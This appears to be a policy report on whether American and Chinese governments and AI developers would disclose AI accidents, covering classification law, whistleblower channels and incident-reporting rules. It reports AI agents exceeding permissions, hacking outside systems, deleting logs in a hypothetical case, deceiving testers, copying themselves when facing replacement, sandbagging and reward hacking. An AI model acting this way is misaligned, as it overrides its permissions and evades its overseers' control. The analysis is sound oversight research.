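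Governments can "misreport" deaths without meaning to deceive. Some health authorities, for example, may record a Covid death only when they are certain of the cause, contrary to WHO's guidelines. Karlinsky and Shayo acknowledge this in passages quoted by Gizmodo's *Roughly Half the World's Governments Underestimated Covid Deaths by the Millions*, and they do not claim that weak institutions caused the undercount.

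They also found that countries with strong checks on the government reported more accurately, but countries that held elections during the pandemic misreported more. A government facing an election has more to gain from reporting a low death toll, and without independent institutions it may also be able to publish a false one.

India, Sen's main example, had the largest undercount in absolute terms. The government reported about 500,000 deaths, while Karlinsky and Shayo estimate about 4.5 million. That gap is more than half of the total undercount across their 134 countries. Some of the gap reflects incomplete death registration, and some researchers no longer classed India as a full democracy by then. Even so, competitive elections and a large press did not produce an accurate official count.

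Press freedom and democracy may have made it easier for others to correct the death count. Gizmodo reports that local journalists used freedom of information laws to obtain some of the death records in the study.

Reporting also varied within a single autocracy. Sonin and Lamberova compared 83 Russian regions and found that manipulation of Covid information varied with the strength of local civil society and of the opposition in regional parliaments. False information also made people less likely to follow lockdown rules. *Encouraged to Cheat?* links undercounting in Russia's regions to officials' career concerns, a motive much like the one behind the adjusted accident figures in China's provinces.

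### What is missing from the record

A disaster that a government hides completely does not appear in any dataset. Suppose an open country and a secretive one each have 50 serious accidents, and outsiders learn of 45 in the open country and 10 in the secretive one. Anyone counting accidents from public records would think the open country had four and a half times as many.

The same problem affects disclosure lags. If the secretive country's ten known accidents came to light after a month on average, that average leaves out the 40 that never did. The outbreak studies have this problem too. *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications* drew its 398 outbreaks from WHO's published announcements, and WHO had verified all 281 of Chan's. Neither sample could include an outbreak that WHO never heard of, so such studies probably make secretive governments look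 faster to disclose than they are.

Lists of cover-ups can mislead in the opposite direction, because every known cover-up eventually failed. Historians have read many Soviet files because the Soviet Union collapsed, but some comparable American files are still closed. This could make Soviet secrecy look more exceptional than it was. Nobody can tell from the known cases alone how far the two distortions cancel out.

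Researchers can partly avoid this problem by measuring something the government doesn't control, as Martinez did with light and the Chinese pollution study did with automatic monitors. Excess mortality is nearly as good, but it usually depends on the state's own register of deaths. The Covid studies also show only how truthfully governments described a disaster everyone knew about. They are much weaker evidence about accidents that could have been kept secret.

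### Secret programmes inside democracies

Even with all its controls, Neumayer and Plümper's statistical model explained only about 18% of the variation in the gap between excess and official deaths. Knowing that a country is democratic is therefore little help in judging how accurately it reported deaths in a given month, and even less help in judging how one of its secret laboratories would report an accident.

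The features that seem to make democracies report more accurately are also largely absent from classified work. Neumayer and Plümper point to free media that can expose irregularities and to health institutions that collect data independently of the government. Journalists can't inspect a classified laboratory, and the people who record its accidents usually work for the programme or its sponsor. In this respect, the programme's accident reports resemble an autocracy's public investment figures more than a democracy's death register. The Green Run at Hanford stayed secret for decades despite a free press and regular elections.

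Democracies may still disclose more eventually, since the campaigners and reporters who pressed for Hanford's records did not risk prison by doing so. But that doesn't show that a democracy would warn anyone in time.

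## What secrecy rules would govern a state-run American AI project?

Most of the rules that would apply to an accident in a classified American AI project are older than AI. They forbid officials to keep an accident secret just because it is embarrassing. But the officials who decide what is secret usually work for the agency that had the accident, and an engineer who disagrees with them could go to prison for telling a newspaper about it.

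### What officials may classify

The main rules are in an executive order that President Barack Obama signed in 2009. They still applied in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the classification system.

Under ISOO's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), an official may classify information only after finding that the government owns, produces or controls it, and that its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security in a way the official can describe. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, which include scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems. A report on a misbehaving AI model could easily fit both of these categories. According to the Congressional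 Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an order that President Trump signed in June 2026 already treats AI as both a strategic asset and a means of attack.

The ownership condition separates private from government work. A company's tests of its own model on its own computers generally fall outside the order. If the company runs the same tests for the Pentagon under a classified contract, officials can classify the results.

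Many records would become classified without anyone making a new decision to classify them, because anyone who extracts or summarises classified material must carry its markings into the new document. Agencies already use AI with classified information, and ISOO (2026) issued guidance on this in March. If a model misbehaved while reading classified documents, a log that reproduced its work would normally be classified too.

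The order forbids officials to classify information to "conceal violations of law, inefficiency, or administrative error" or to prevent embarrassment. This ban is easy to satisfy because it depends on the official's purpose. A report on how a model evaded its controls would probably describe a real weakness that a foreign spy could use. An official could classify it for that reason and also be glad that the public would not see it.

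The penalties are lopsided too. Officials who break an executive order risk a reprimand or the loss of their jobs but have not committed a crime, according to a chapter on classification published by FAS. Someone who leaks national defence information can get ten years in prison under the Espionage Act, which makes no exception for leaks in the public interest.

Staff who think a secrecy marking is improper can challenge it internally. The order says they are "encouraged and expected" to do so, provides for an impartial review and forbids retribution. They can appeal to an interagency panel, whose procedures ISOO revised in August 2026. A successful challenge would remove the marking from a report but would not require anyone to publish it.

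An agency head can also choose to warn people. The order allows emergency disclosure to people without clearances when there is an imminent threat to life. In exceptional cases, it also allows officials to declassify information because the public interest outweighs the damage disclosure could do. Neither provision requires an agency to disclose anything.

### Could AI be "born secret"?

Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons information, is secret from the moment it is created, even if a private citizen works it out from public sources. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that an AI model's output could be Restricted Data if it explained how to build a nuclear bomb. If a company released a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) contained retrievable bomb designs, the weights might be Restricted Data too.

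Their main precedent is a 1979 case against The Progressive, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had used interviews and public information, but a judge temporarily stopped publication because Morland had combined the facts in a new way. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information by Chuck Hansen, the historian who later wrote about the Goldsboro accident. No higher court ruled on the merits, so it is uncertain how far judges would extend the doctrine to AI.

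Most alarming findings about AI, such as a model lying to its testers or copying itself to another computer, would not be Restricted Data because they would contain no information about nuclear weapons. Congress would have to pass a new law to make such findings automatically secret as soon as they are made. But if a test showed that a model could design a working nuclear bomb, the details would be secret before anyone had decided whether to warn the public.

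### Who in Congress would know?

The government can restrict access further by putting a project in a special access programme. The 2009 order permits this when the threat to the information is exceptional and ordinary clearance rules are not enough. Staff then need specific approval to enter the programme, even if they have a top-secret clearance.

The Defense Department normally has to tell the House and Senate armed services and appropriations committees about a new programme 30 days before it starts. It must also send them yearly reports on matters such as cost and milestones. The secretary can waive the full reports when he judges that they would harm national security. He must then inform the chair and the senior opposition member of each committee, who together make up eight of Congress's 535 voting members. Intelligence programmes have their own committees and notification rules.

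Those eight could question the secretary or try to cut the programme's funding, but they could not openly tell colleagues why. Members do have unusual legal protection when they disclose secrets in congressional proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read part of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record, and the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protected him from prosecution for doing so. Few members have followed his example, and Congress can discipline those who do.

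### Asking for the files

A journalist who suspected an accident could request records under the Freedom of Information Act. The act's first exemption, quoted in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1*, lets an agency withhold records that are "in fact properly classified". The requester can therefore argue in court that officials marked a report secret only to hide a mistake, although judges usually defer to the agency. Other exemptions cover Restricted Data and companies' trade secrets.

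The 2009 order also lets officials classify a previously undisclosed record after someone requests it, as long as a senior official takes part and reviews each document. An agency may also refuse to say whether any records exist. Lawyers call this a "Glomar response", after the K-129 salvage ship, the Hughes Glomar Explorer. In 1975 a journalist asked for records of the CIA's attempts to suppress news about the ship, and the CIA would neither confirm nor deny that it had any.

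### The B-29 accident report

The state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence from a lawsuit. The Supreme Court set out the modern rules in United States v. Reynolds (1953), a case about an accident.

On 6 October 1948 a B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia, killing nine people. The widows of three civilians on board sued for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force said that releasing it would endanger national security. It refused to show the report even to the trial judge, who then ruled for the widows.

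The Supreme Court overturned that ruling by six votes to three without reading the report. It held that the head of a department must claim the privilege personally, and that a judge must then decide whether there is a reasonable danger that the evidence would expose military secrets. If the circumstances alone show such a danger, the judge should not insist on seeing the document. The widows settled for $170,000, about three-quarters of what the trial court had awarded.

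In 2000 Judith Loether, the daughter of one of the dead men, found the declassified report through the internet. It showed that the Air Force had not modified the engines' exhaust system to reduce the risk of fire, as its own technical orders required. The report contained no technical description of the secret equipment. The families concluded that the Air Force had lied to the courts to hide its negligence, and they sued to reopen the case.

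A federal appeals court rejected the families' claim in 2005. It reasoned that the Air Force might have meant to protect information about the bomber and its mission as well as the equipment, and in 1948 the B-29 was still in service as a nuclear bomber. This weakens the accusation of deliberate fraud but doesn't show that the secrecy was necessary. Because the families were trying to overturn a settlement half a century old, they had to meet a much higher standard of proof than they would have in 1953. Whatever the Air Force intended, a judge who read the report could have found evidence of negligence that the widows never saw.

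The Justice Department promised in 2009 not to defend the state secrets privilege when an agency uses it to hide errors or prevent embarrassment. That policy has the same weakness as the ban on improper classification, since an accident report can contain both an embarrassing mistake and a real secret. If a classified AI system damaged a hospital's computers, the hospital might know it had a case but be unable to prove it.

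### Whom could an engineer tell?

Cleared staff may report problems to their managers, to their agency's inspector general (an internal watchdog) and, under certain conditions, to Congress. In the intelligence agencies, an employee or contractor can report an "urgent concern", which includes a serious problem in an intelligence activity involving classified information. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the concern is credible, and the agency head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general doesn't pass it on, the person who reported it can approach the committees, but must first notify the agency head and follow security instructions.

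This channel nearly failed in 2019, when an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint urgent and credible, but the acting director of national intelligence did not forward it to Congress within seven days. Justice Department lawyers had advised him that the law did not require him to. The inspector general told Congress that a complaint existed, and the administration handed it over under political pressure about six weeks after the officer filed it.

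An engineer's concern about an AI model might also fall outside the legal definitions. The law on urgent concerns excludes differences of opinion about public policy, and a manager could describe a dispute over a model's safety as one. Another law protects federal contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that such a danger may be hard to prove for AI because experts disagree widely about the risks. The same law excludes contractors' disclosures about the activities of intelligence agencies.

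None of these laws protects someone who gives classified information to the press. The engineer could probably say in public that she had resigned over safety, but not what the model had done.

### AI laws that exempt national security

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities. But Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. Because the exclusion is limited to exclusive use, an American company that sells a model in Europe and also supplies it to the Pentagon still has European duties for the commercial product. Those duties would be unlikely to cover an incident on an American classified network.

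The White House budget office's April 2025 instructions to federal agencies include risk checks and public lists of how agencies use AI, but they similarly exclude national security systems.

U.S. states cannot regulate the federal government's operations, so their laws would not bind a federally run project. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to private developers, but not where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A contract that imposed secrecy could therefore override the law's duty to report.

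The California law has missed incidents that involved no state secrets. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* says state officials decided that the Hugging Face hack did not meet the law's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify European authorities, but the EU rules do not require an independent investigation. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported that a panel that advised Governor Gavin Newsom has since recommended cutting the state's reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours and protecting contractors and former employees who speak out.

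### What Washington had set up by late 2026

The White House Accord of September 2026 asks each company to monitor its models, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and to hire an outside auditor. An independent committee of the company's board receives the results, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The government does not choose the auditor. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that in December the signatories also promised to have minimum standards for these controls by the end of January 2027. If an auditor found a serious fault, the company could comply with all four requirements without telling anyone else outside the company.

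The Super Intelligence Force, the federal task force set up in October, soon had an incident to deal with. Anthropic had been testing whether a model could fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website. Between May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Anthropic reported this itself.

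The task force responded by telling AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. It put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, in charge of designing an incident-reporting system. But it did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Two days later, its chairman, Jay Clayton, said it was considering mandatory reporting (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*). Clayton could also let the industry create its own body to set safety standards, as Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. The task force's recommendations are due in February 2027.

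Michael told the task force in November that work on national reporting standards was progressing. At the end of that month, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decided how, when and what to report.

The table sets out who learns what under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | What it asks for | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Findings of internal teams and outside auditors | A committee of the company's board |
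| Super Intelligence Force | Immediate notice of incidents, with the procedure still in preparation | Federal officials |
| Classified testing under the June order | Voluntary access to models before release | The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies |
| Genesis Mission | Yearly progress reports from the Energy Department | The president |

Classified testing comes closest to a system for finding alarming capabilities early. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) directs agencies to measure how good models are at cyberattacks, and gives the NSA's director the final say on which models count as especially capable. Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order doesn't direct them to publish anything. It also covers only cyber abilities, so the tests might not flag a model that had learned to deceive its overseers.

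The Genesis Mission's platform must follow "applicable classification" rules, according to Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025). Its projects in fusion or new materials may publish freely, but an accident in its weapons-related work would fall under ordinary secrecy rules.

### An incident on a classified network

Suppose an AI agent on a secret Pentagon network has permission to summarise maintenance reports. It uses an administrator's password to open files outside its assignment, then deletes part of the log. An engineer at the developer who has a security clearance notices the gap.

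She tells the programme manager, who can shut the agent down. If he does, that solves the most urgent part of the problem, and the system has worked for the people inside it.

Her own company is harder to inform. Most of its safety researchers have no clearance, so they cannot read the log. The company's outside auditor and board cannot read it either, unless the Pentagon clears them and agrees that they need to know. If the company sells a similar model to banks, it may not find out that the banks' version could have the same fault. Secrecy would then leave the public exposed to a danger that the Pentagon had already dealt with on its network.

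The Super Intelligence Force could learn of the incident, since its leaders include the director of national intelligence and a Pentagon official. But the reporting system under discussion is meant for developers, and it is unclear whether it would cover an incident that the developer is forbidden to describe. The official designing the system may also have a conflict of interest, because that official works for the department that would have the most to explain.

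If the manager ignores the engineer, she can go to the Pentagon's inspector general, who has cleared investigators. The secretary of defense can stop some of that office's investigations to protect national security, but Congress must be told. Members of the armed services committees could demand a closed briefing, but only a few of them will know the programme exists if it is one of the most restricted kind.

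Officials in California and Brussels would probably hear nothing. A journalist could ask for the records, but she would need a reason to suspect an incident, and the Pentagon could decline to say whether there had been one. Dozens of people might know by then what had happened, but they would all be forbidden to discuss it in public.

### Would better reporting channels help?

Hastings-Woodhouse offers the most detailed plan for a government project that might build AI as capable as people at all mental tasks. Technical teams would report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever they increased the computing power behind a model by a set amount, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities. The thresholds for reporting would be lower than those for halting work, to give the leadership some warning.

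For emergencies, she recommends copying CRITIC, a system that carries urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, around 1960, it cut the average delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. It sends a message to all recipients at once, which avoids the long chain of managers who softened bad news in the Soviet Union. Staff who disagreed with a safety decision could appeal to a panel outside their chain of command, and someone else would present their case so that they could stay anonymous. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already runs similar panels for its engineers. Even junior staff could briefly pause a training run.

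These ideas would make it much harder for a project's leaders to remain ignorant. But the reports on dangerous abilities would go to the project's board, chosen officials in the executive branch, and audit and risk teams, not to the public. That is reasonable for a plan about keeping the project safe, and publishing every dangerous ability could help attackers. However, outsiders would depend on the board's willingness to speak.

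Alejandro Ortega's *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a system based on those used in civilian nuclear power, aviation and risky biological research. Before deploying a model, developers would have to make a case that it was safe for national security. They would also have to report later incidents to a government agency, which could require changes to their safety procedures. This would fix much of what is wrong with the voluntary system of 2026, but it assumes that the developer and the regulator are separate, and in a state-run project the government would be both.

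Inspectors general are supposed to solve that problem, and they publish some unclassified findings about secret programmes. But their independence is limited. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the inspectors general of more than a dozen agencies, including the Defense and Energy Departments.

An outside board with security clearances and a duty to publish would do more. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988, inspects the government's nuclear weapons plants. It posts regular unclassified reports on problems at the sites, and the energy secretary must answer its formal recommendations in public. In 2018 the Energy Department tried to restrict the board's access to information and facilities, and Congress responded by strengthening the board's access rights in law.

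A similar board for AI could publish a short notice after each serious incident. The board might give the date, state that a model had exceeded its permissions, and say whether commercial versions could have the same fault, while keeping the technical details in a secret annex. The 2009 order already requires officials to separate classified passages in this way whenever practicable. Publishing a notice would be difficult if the project's existence were secret, because even one line would reveal it.

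## Would Chinese developers disclose an AI accident?

A Chinese AI company that suffers a serious cybersecurity incident must tell the authorities within four hours, but it has no similar duty to tell the public. Colville notes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that the United States has no comprehensive federal law guaranteeing public disclosure either. But Chinese companies are also subject to secrecy and publication rules that can stop them from disclosing an accident voluntarily. Officials in Beijing might therefore learn of an accident within hours without the public finding out.

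### What Chinese law keeps secret

China's secrecy law dates from 1988, and its latest revision took effect on 1 May 2024. The National People's Congress's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) covers matters whose disclosure could harm national security or interests, in fields including defence, science and technology, and economic and social development. The national secrecy administration sets the detailed scope of state secrets, except for military secrets, whose scope the Central Military Commission sets. Every company and citizen has a duty to guard state secrets.

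An army AI project would therefore follow the army's own secrecy rules. The position of a private developer is less clear. Officials have to follow a legal procedure to make something a state secret, so a log of a misbehaving model doesn't become one automatically. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* says the revision mainly affects government agencies and companies with access to state secrets. A developer that supplies the police or the army could easily be one of these companies. The law requires officials to disclose what other laws say they must, but this is little help if no other law requires anyone to publish AI accidents.

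The 2024 revision also mentions "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could have an adverse impact if disclosed. Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* warns businesses that the law does not clearly define the term. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that the risk is smaller because the category applies mainly to government bodies and already appeared in a 2005 law on civil servants. If that is right, the category matters most after a company has reported an accident, because it gives the officials who received the report a reason to keep it secret.

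The Chinese government has kept even the death tolls of disasters secret. In August 1975 the Banqiao dam in Henan province collapsed after a typhoon. Estimates of the death toll range from about 26,000 to more than 200,000, but people elsewhere in the country could not learn how bad the flood had been. Death tolls from natural disasters remained state secrets in China until September 2005. The government relaxed the rule without any change of regime, two years after the SARS cover-up had embarrassed it.

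### Deadlines for telling the authorities

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, has issued detailed rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The rules standardise duties already found in other laws, according to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025). They sort incidents into four levels, and companies must report the top three. The table gives some of the thresholds.

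| Level | Critical infrastructure stops working for | People whose data is lost | Direct economic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatively major | 10 minutes | 1 million | 5 million yuan ($700,000) |
| Major | 1 hour | 10 million | 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) |
| Particularly major | 6 hours | 100 million | 100 million yuan ($14 million) |

Companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids, have one hour to report. Other companies have four hours to tell the CAC's provincial office, which then has one hour to report a major incident to Beijing. The national regulator should therefore hear of a major incident at an ordinary company within five hours. According to Latham & Watkins' *China’s CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures*, the reporting period probably starts when the company becomes aware of the incident. If so, a company has no deadline for reporting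 an accident it hasn't noticed.

A company that doesn't yet know the cause must send the basic facts first and the rest later. This should prevent some of the delay seen in Wuhan, where officials could wait for certainty before raising the alarm. Within 30 days of resolving the incident, the company must send a full review of what caused it and who was responsible.

The penalties also encourage candour. A company that delays, falsifies or conceals a report faces heavier punishment if serious harm results. One that took reasonable precautions, limited the damage and reported promptly may get a lighter penalty or none, a promise the managers at Chernobyl didn't have. But a careless company has less to gain from reporting, because it can't show that it took reasonable precautions.

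The thresholds fit AI accidents poorly. They are mostly based on damage to networks, data and money, which a model that lies to its testers may not cause. An AI agent that escaped its test environment and was caught within minutes would probably also fall below the thresholds, unless an industry-specific rule required a report. Companies are therefore least clearly obliged to report the alarming findings that outsiders are least likely to discover.

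A 2023 regulation on generative AI has its own reporting duty. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, Article 14 requires companies to promptly remove unlawful AI-generated content, retrain their models where necessary, and report the content and any misuse by users to the authorities. The institute notes that this system is for controlling information and has no direct connection to catastrophic risks. The regulation also doesn't apply to models that a company hasn't offered to the public in China, so it doesn't cover most accidents in internal testing.

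### Software flaws and the Log4j case

Another rule, in force since September 2021, restricts what companies may say about software flaws. A company that learns of a security flaw in its own product must tell the industry ministry within two days. Researchers normally may not publish a flaw before the maker fixes it, and they may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker.

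Two months after the rule took effect, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a very serious flaw in Log4j, a free program used on servers worldwide. Alibaba Cloud told the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains Log4j, but did not promptly tell the ministry. In December the ministry suspended an information-sharing partnership with the company for six months.

The rule allowed Alibaba Cloud to tell Apache, so the ministry was punishing the company for not telling the government too. The penalty was mild, but other companies could see that the ministry expected to be among the first to know. This matters for AI because an escaping model may use a previously unknown flaw, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. A Chinese developer in that position could describe the escape in general terms, but would have to be careful about publishing details that would let foreign companies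 check their own systems.

Colville describes a recent example of the same pressure. Z.ai, a Beijing developer, kept a public list of software flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found, and said the list included only flaws that were already public. The company later removed the list from its website, where it now says it will publish future findings through state databases.

### What officials expect of AI agents

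Chinese officials have written about AI escaping human control since at least September 2024, when the first version of a national AI safety framework said that future systems might acquire outside resources, copy themselves and seek power. The second version, a year later, added a principle of preventing loss of control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

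In May 2026 the CAC and two other government bodies issued guidance on AI agents. It tells developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Agents in sensitive fields may face extra tests and product recalls. China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. It relies on developers' duties, security assessments and outside testing, and has not proposed the independent monitors inside AI companies that Anthropic has advocated.

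The third version of the framework came out on 14 September 2026, at the opening of a national cybersecurity week. A standards committee wrote it under the CAC's guidance with help from research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that models may gain access without permission, deceive testers and hide their abilities. It cites industry reports that some models have refused to shut down, deliberately done worse on tests, or broken out of test environments and hacked real systems. It does not name the models or their developers. It also criticises closed models, whose workings only the developer can see, as hard for outsiders to audit.

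The law professor Wen Yuheng explains in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework is not binding, but regulators may use it as a benchmark. Because of the framework, if a Chinese developer reported an escape to the CAC, officials there would understand why it mattered, so ignorance would be a less plausible explanation for official silence.

### What developers have disclosed

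Chinese developers have published some unflattering accounts of their own systems. Researchers working on ROME, an AI agent linked to the technology company Alibaba, reported that it had connected to an outside computer without being told to and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Security systems detected and stopped the activity, and there was no evidence that the agent had established itself on the outside computer. News media reported the case widely in March 2026, before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

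In September DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers, described agents in its production training system that had looked for answers through unintended channels. They had tried to forge user requests and get round safeguards, and DeepSeek tightened access in response. Both cases appear in The Straits Times' *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, a Reuters investigation. A DeepSeek paper co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy", according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026).

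Colville searched Chinese developers' technical papers for other admissions. He found reports of agents that had used network connections left open in their test environments, and of some that had crashed their developers' own systems. None described an agent breaking out of a properly secured sandbox or causing an incident on somebody else's systems. The papers did discuss the underlying problem openly. Alibaba's Qwen team wrote in June that reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended, was an inevitable result of prolonged training towards an imperfect goal.

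These papers show that Chinese developers are able and sometimes willing to publish bad news. But the incidents were small, and the developers had contained them. Describing such an incident in a technical paper can help a company's reputation by showing that its monitoring works. A company would find it much harder to announce that its agent had broken into a hospital or a ministry.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a set of AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to increase transparency, set up safety teams and test their models rigorously. The organisers, who work closely with a think tank under the industry ministry, asked the firms to report by 15 March 2025 on what they were doing, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). The commitments have no binding means of enforcement.

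Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, finds the Chinese commitments strikingly similar to the promises that mostly Western companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. One important difference he notes is that the Seoul signatories agreed to define dangerous abilities in advance and say what they would do if a model reached them, whereas the Chinese commitments focus more on securing data and infrastructure. Without a threshold fixed in advance, outsiders have less basis for saying that a company should have disclosed a problem.

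The China Media Project is more sceptical because of what "AI safety" can mean in China. A national standard issued a few months after the commitments lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Developers must keep at least 2,000 test questions to check that their models give acceptable answers. Ten of the 17 signatories helped to write the standard. This suggests that companies promising transparency about "safety" may report on banned content but not on accidents. It doesn't show that they ignore the danger of AI escaping control, which the framework of September 2026 treats as serious.

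### Comparing Chinese and American openness

Reuters reviewed more than 200 documents, including university papers and technical reports, and interviewed a dozen experts and people familiar with the industry. It found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents using Chinese models had deceived people, copied themselves or tested their limits, but no evidence that any such agent had independently escaped to the wider internet or evaded shutdown.

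In one of the studies, agents competed for contracts in a simulated tender. Those using models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot made at least one false claim in 84% to 88% of sessions, and they lied more after learning from earlier rounds. American models behaved similarly. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that a system using an Alibaba model learned it was about to be replaced and then copied itself to another computing environment without being instructed to.

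Chinese universities and a Shanghai laboratory published much of this work, so academics are evidently able to report bad behaviour by Chinese models. But most of the cases were controlled experiments, and many of the researchers had set out to provoke failures. They don't have to explain to a regulator why they got the result they were looking for. The review therefore gives good evidence that Chinese models can misbehave in the same ways as American ones, but little evidence about whether a company would report an accident. The review also found no escapes, but that finding depends on what people had written down or were willing to tell a reporter.

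The American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed thirty American and Chinese AI companies and found that 60% of the American companies and none of the Chinese ones published detailed information on new risks involving their products, services or customers. The organisation campaigns for the United States to win the AI race, so it had a reason to welcome this result, but that doesn't make the count wrong.

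The bigger problem is that the count covers only voluntary public reporting, so a company that told the Chinese government everything and the public nothing would count as publishing nothing. American companies can also do well in the count by reporting what other people did. Anthropic and OpenAI regularly publish accounts of criminals and foreign governments misusing their models, which is useful but much less embarrassing than admitting that a model had escaped.

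For one indicator in its index, the Future of Life Institute looked for each company's arrangements for reporting serious incidents and notifying governments. Its reference was the EU's code of practice for AI developers, which requires signatories to report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. The institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at any of the five American developers it examined: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, it listed the duties that Chinese law imposes on them.

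Z.ai also told the institute that it had a formal emergency plan for AI safety incidents, with a named commander and staff on duty day and night. It said it could withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours and had 24-hour contacts with government agencies. If the company's claims are accurate, it had a better-developed way of warning its government than some American developers had described, though the plan still wouldn't inform the public.

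In September 2026, the American company OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents and described six that it had not reported before. The framework allows the company to disclose incidents before it has finished investigating them, according to *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* in The Indian Express. The newspaper also reports that China's Moonshot, like Anthropic and Meta, had recently disclosed incidents months after they happened.

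Even a relatively open company can be slow to disclose an incident. In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website for health statistics. OpenAI identified the breach in August but did not tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed a public mailbox. The company later admitted that it should have acted much faster, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*. The Chinese deadline is a matter of hours, but it applies to reports to the Chinese authorities, so it would not have guaranteed Australia an earlier warning.

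### What does the silence mean?

Chinese industry insiders reply that their companies reduce AI's risks in their own way and should not be judged "through a Western lens", according to The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism*. They have a point about the comparison of thirty companies, which gives no credit for reporting to regulators. Chinese developers also release many of their best models as open weights, which anyone can download, inspect and test, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep their leading models closed. Hugging Face used one of Z.ai's open models to analyse the attack by OpenAI's agents because more restricted American models were less useful.

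However, a developer can release a model openly without disclosing an accident. Outsiders who download the model can test how it behaves now, but they can't tell from its weights whether an earlier version escaped during training, or what it did before somebody stopped it.

Another explanation is that Chinese models have not been capable enough to cause serious accidents. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, suggested in September that Chinese developers might need to advance further before they met the risks that American companies were debating. But in July CAC officials told a foreign diplomat that Kimi K3, Moonshot's most advanced model, was three to six months behind its leading American rivals. If that estimate was right, then between October 2026 and January 2027 Chinese models would match the abilities behind July's attack on Hugging Face. In August Kimi K3 got round the restrictions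 of a British government test. Lower capability may explain the lack of serious Chinese accidents up to the summer of 2026, but that explanation will weaken as Chinese models improve.

China also has fewer people who might expose an accident. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents outside China from independent researchers, AI companies, companies that rogue agents had breached, and government testers. Reuters found that Chinese developers had faced less public scrutiny and fewer calls from whistleblowing employees. According to Colville, many of these developers have no whistleblower policy. If a rogue agent broke into a Chinese company, the company would have to report a serious breach to the regulator, but it could choose not to tell the public.

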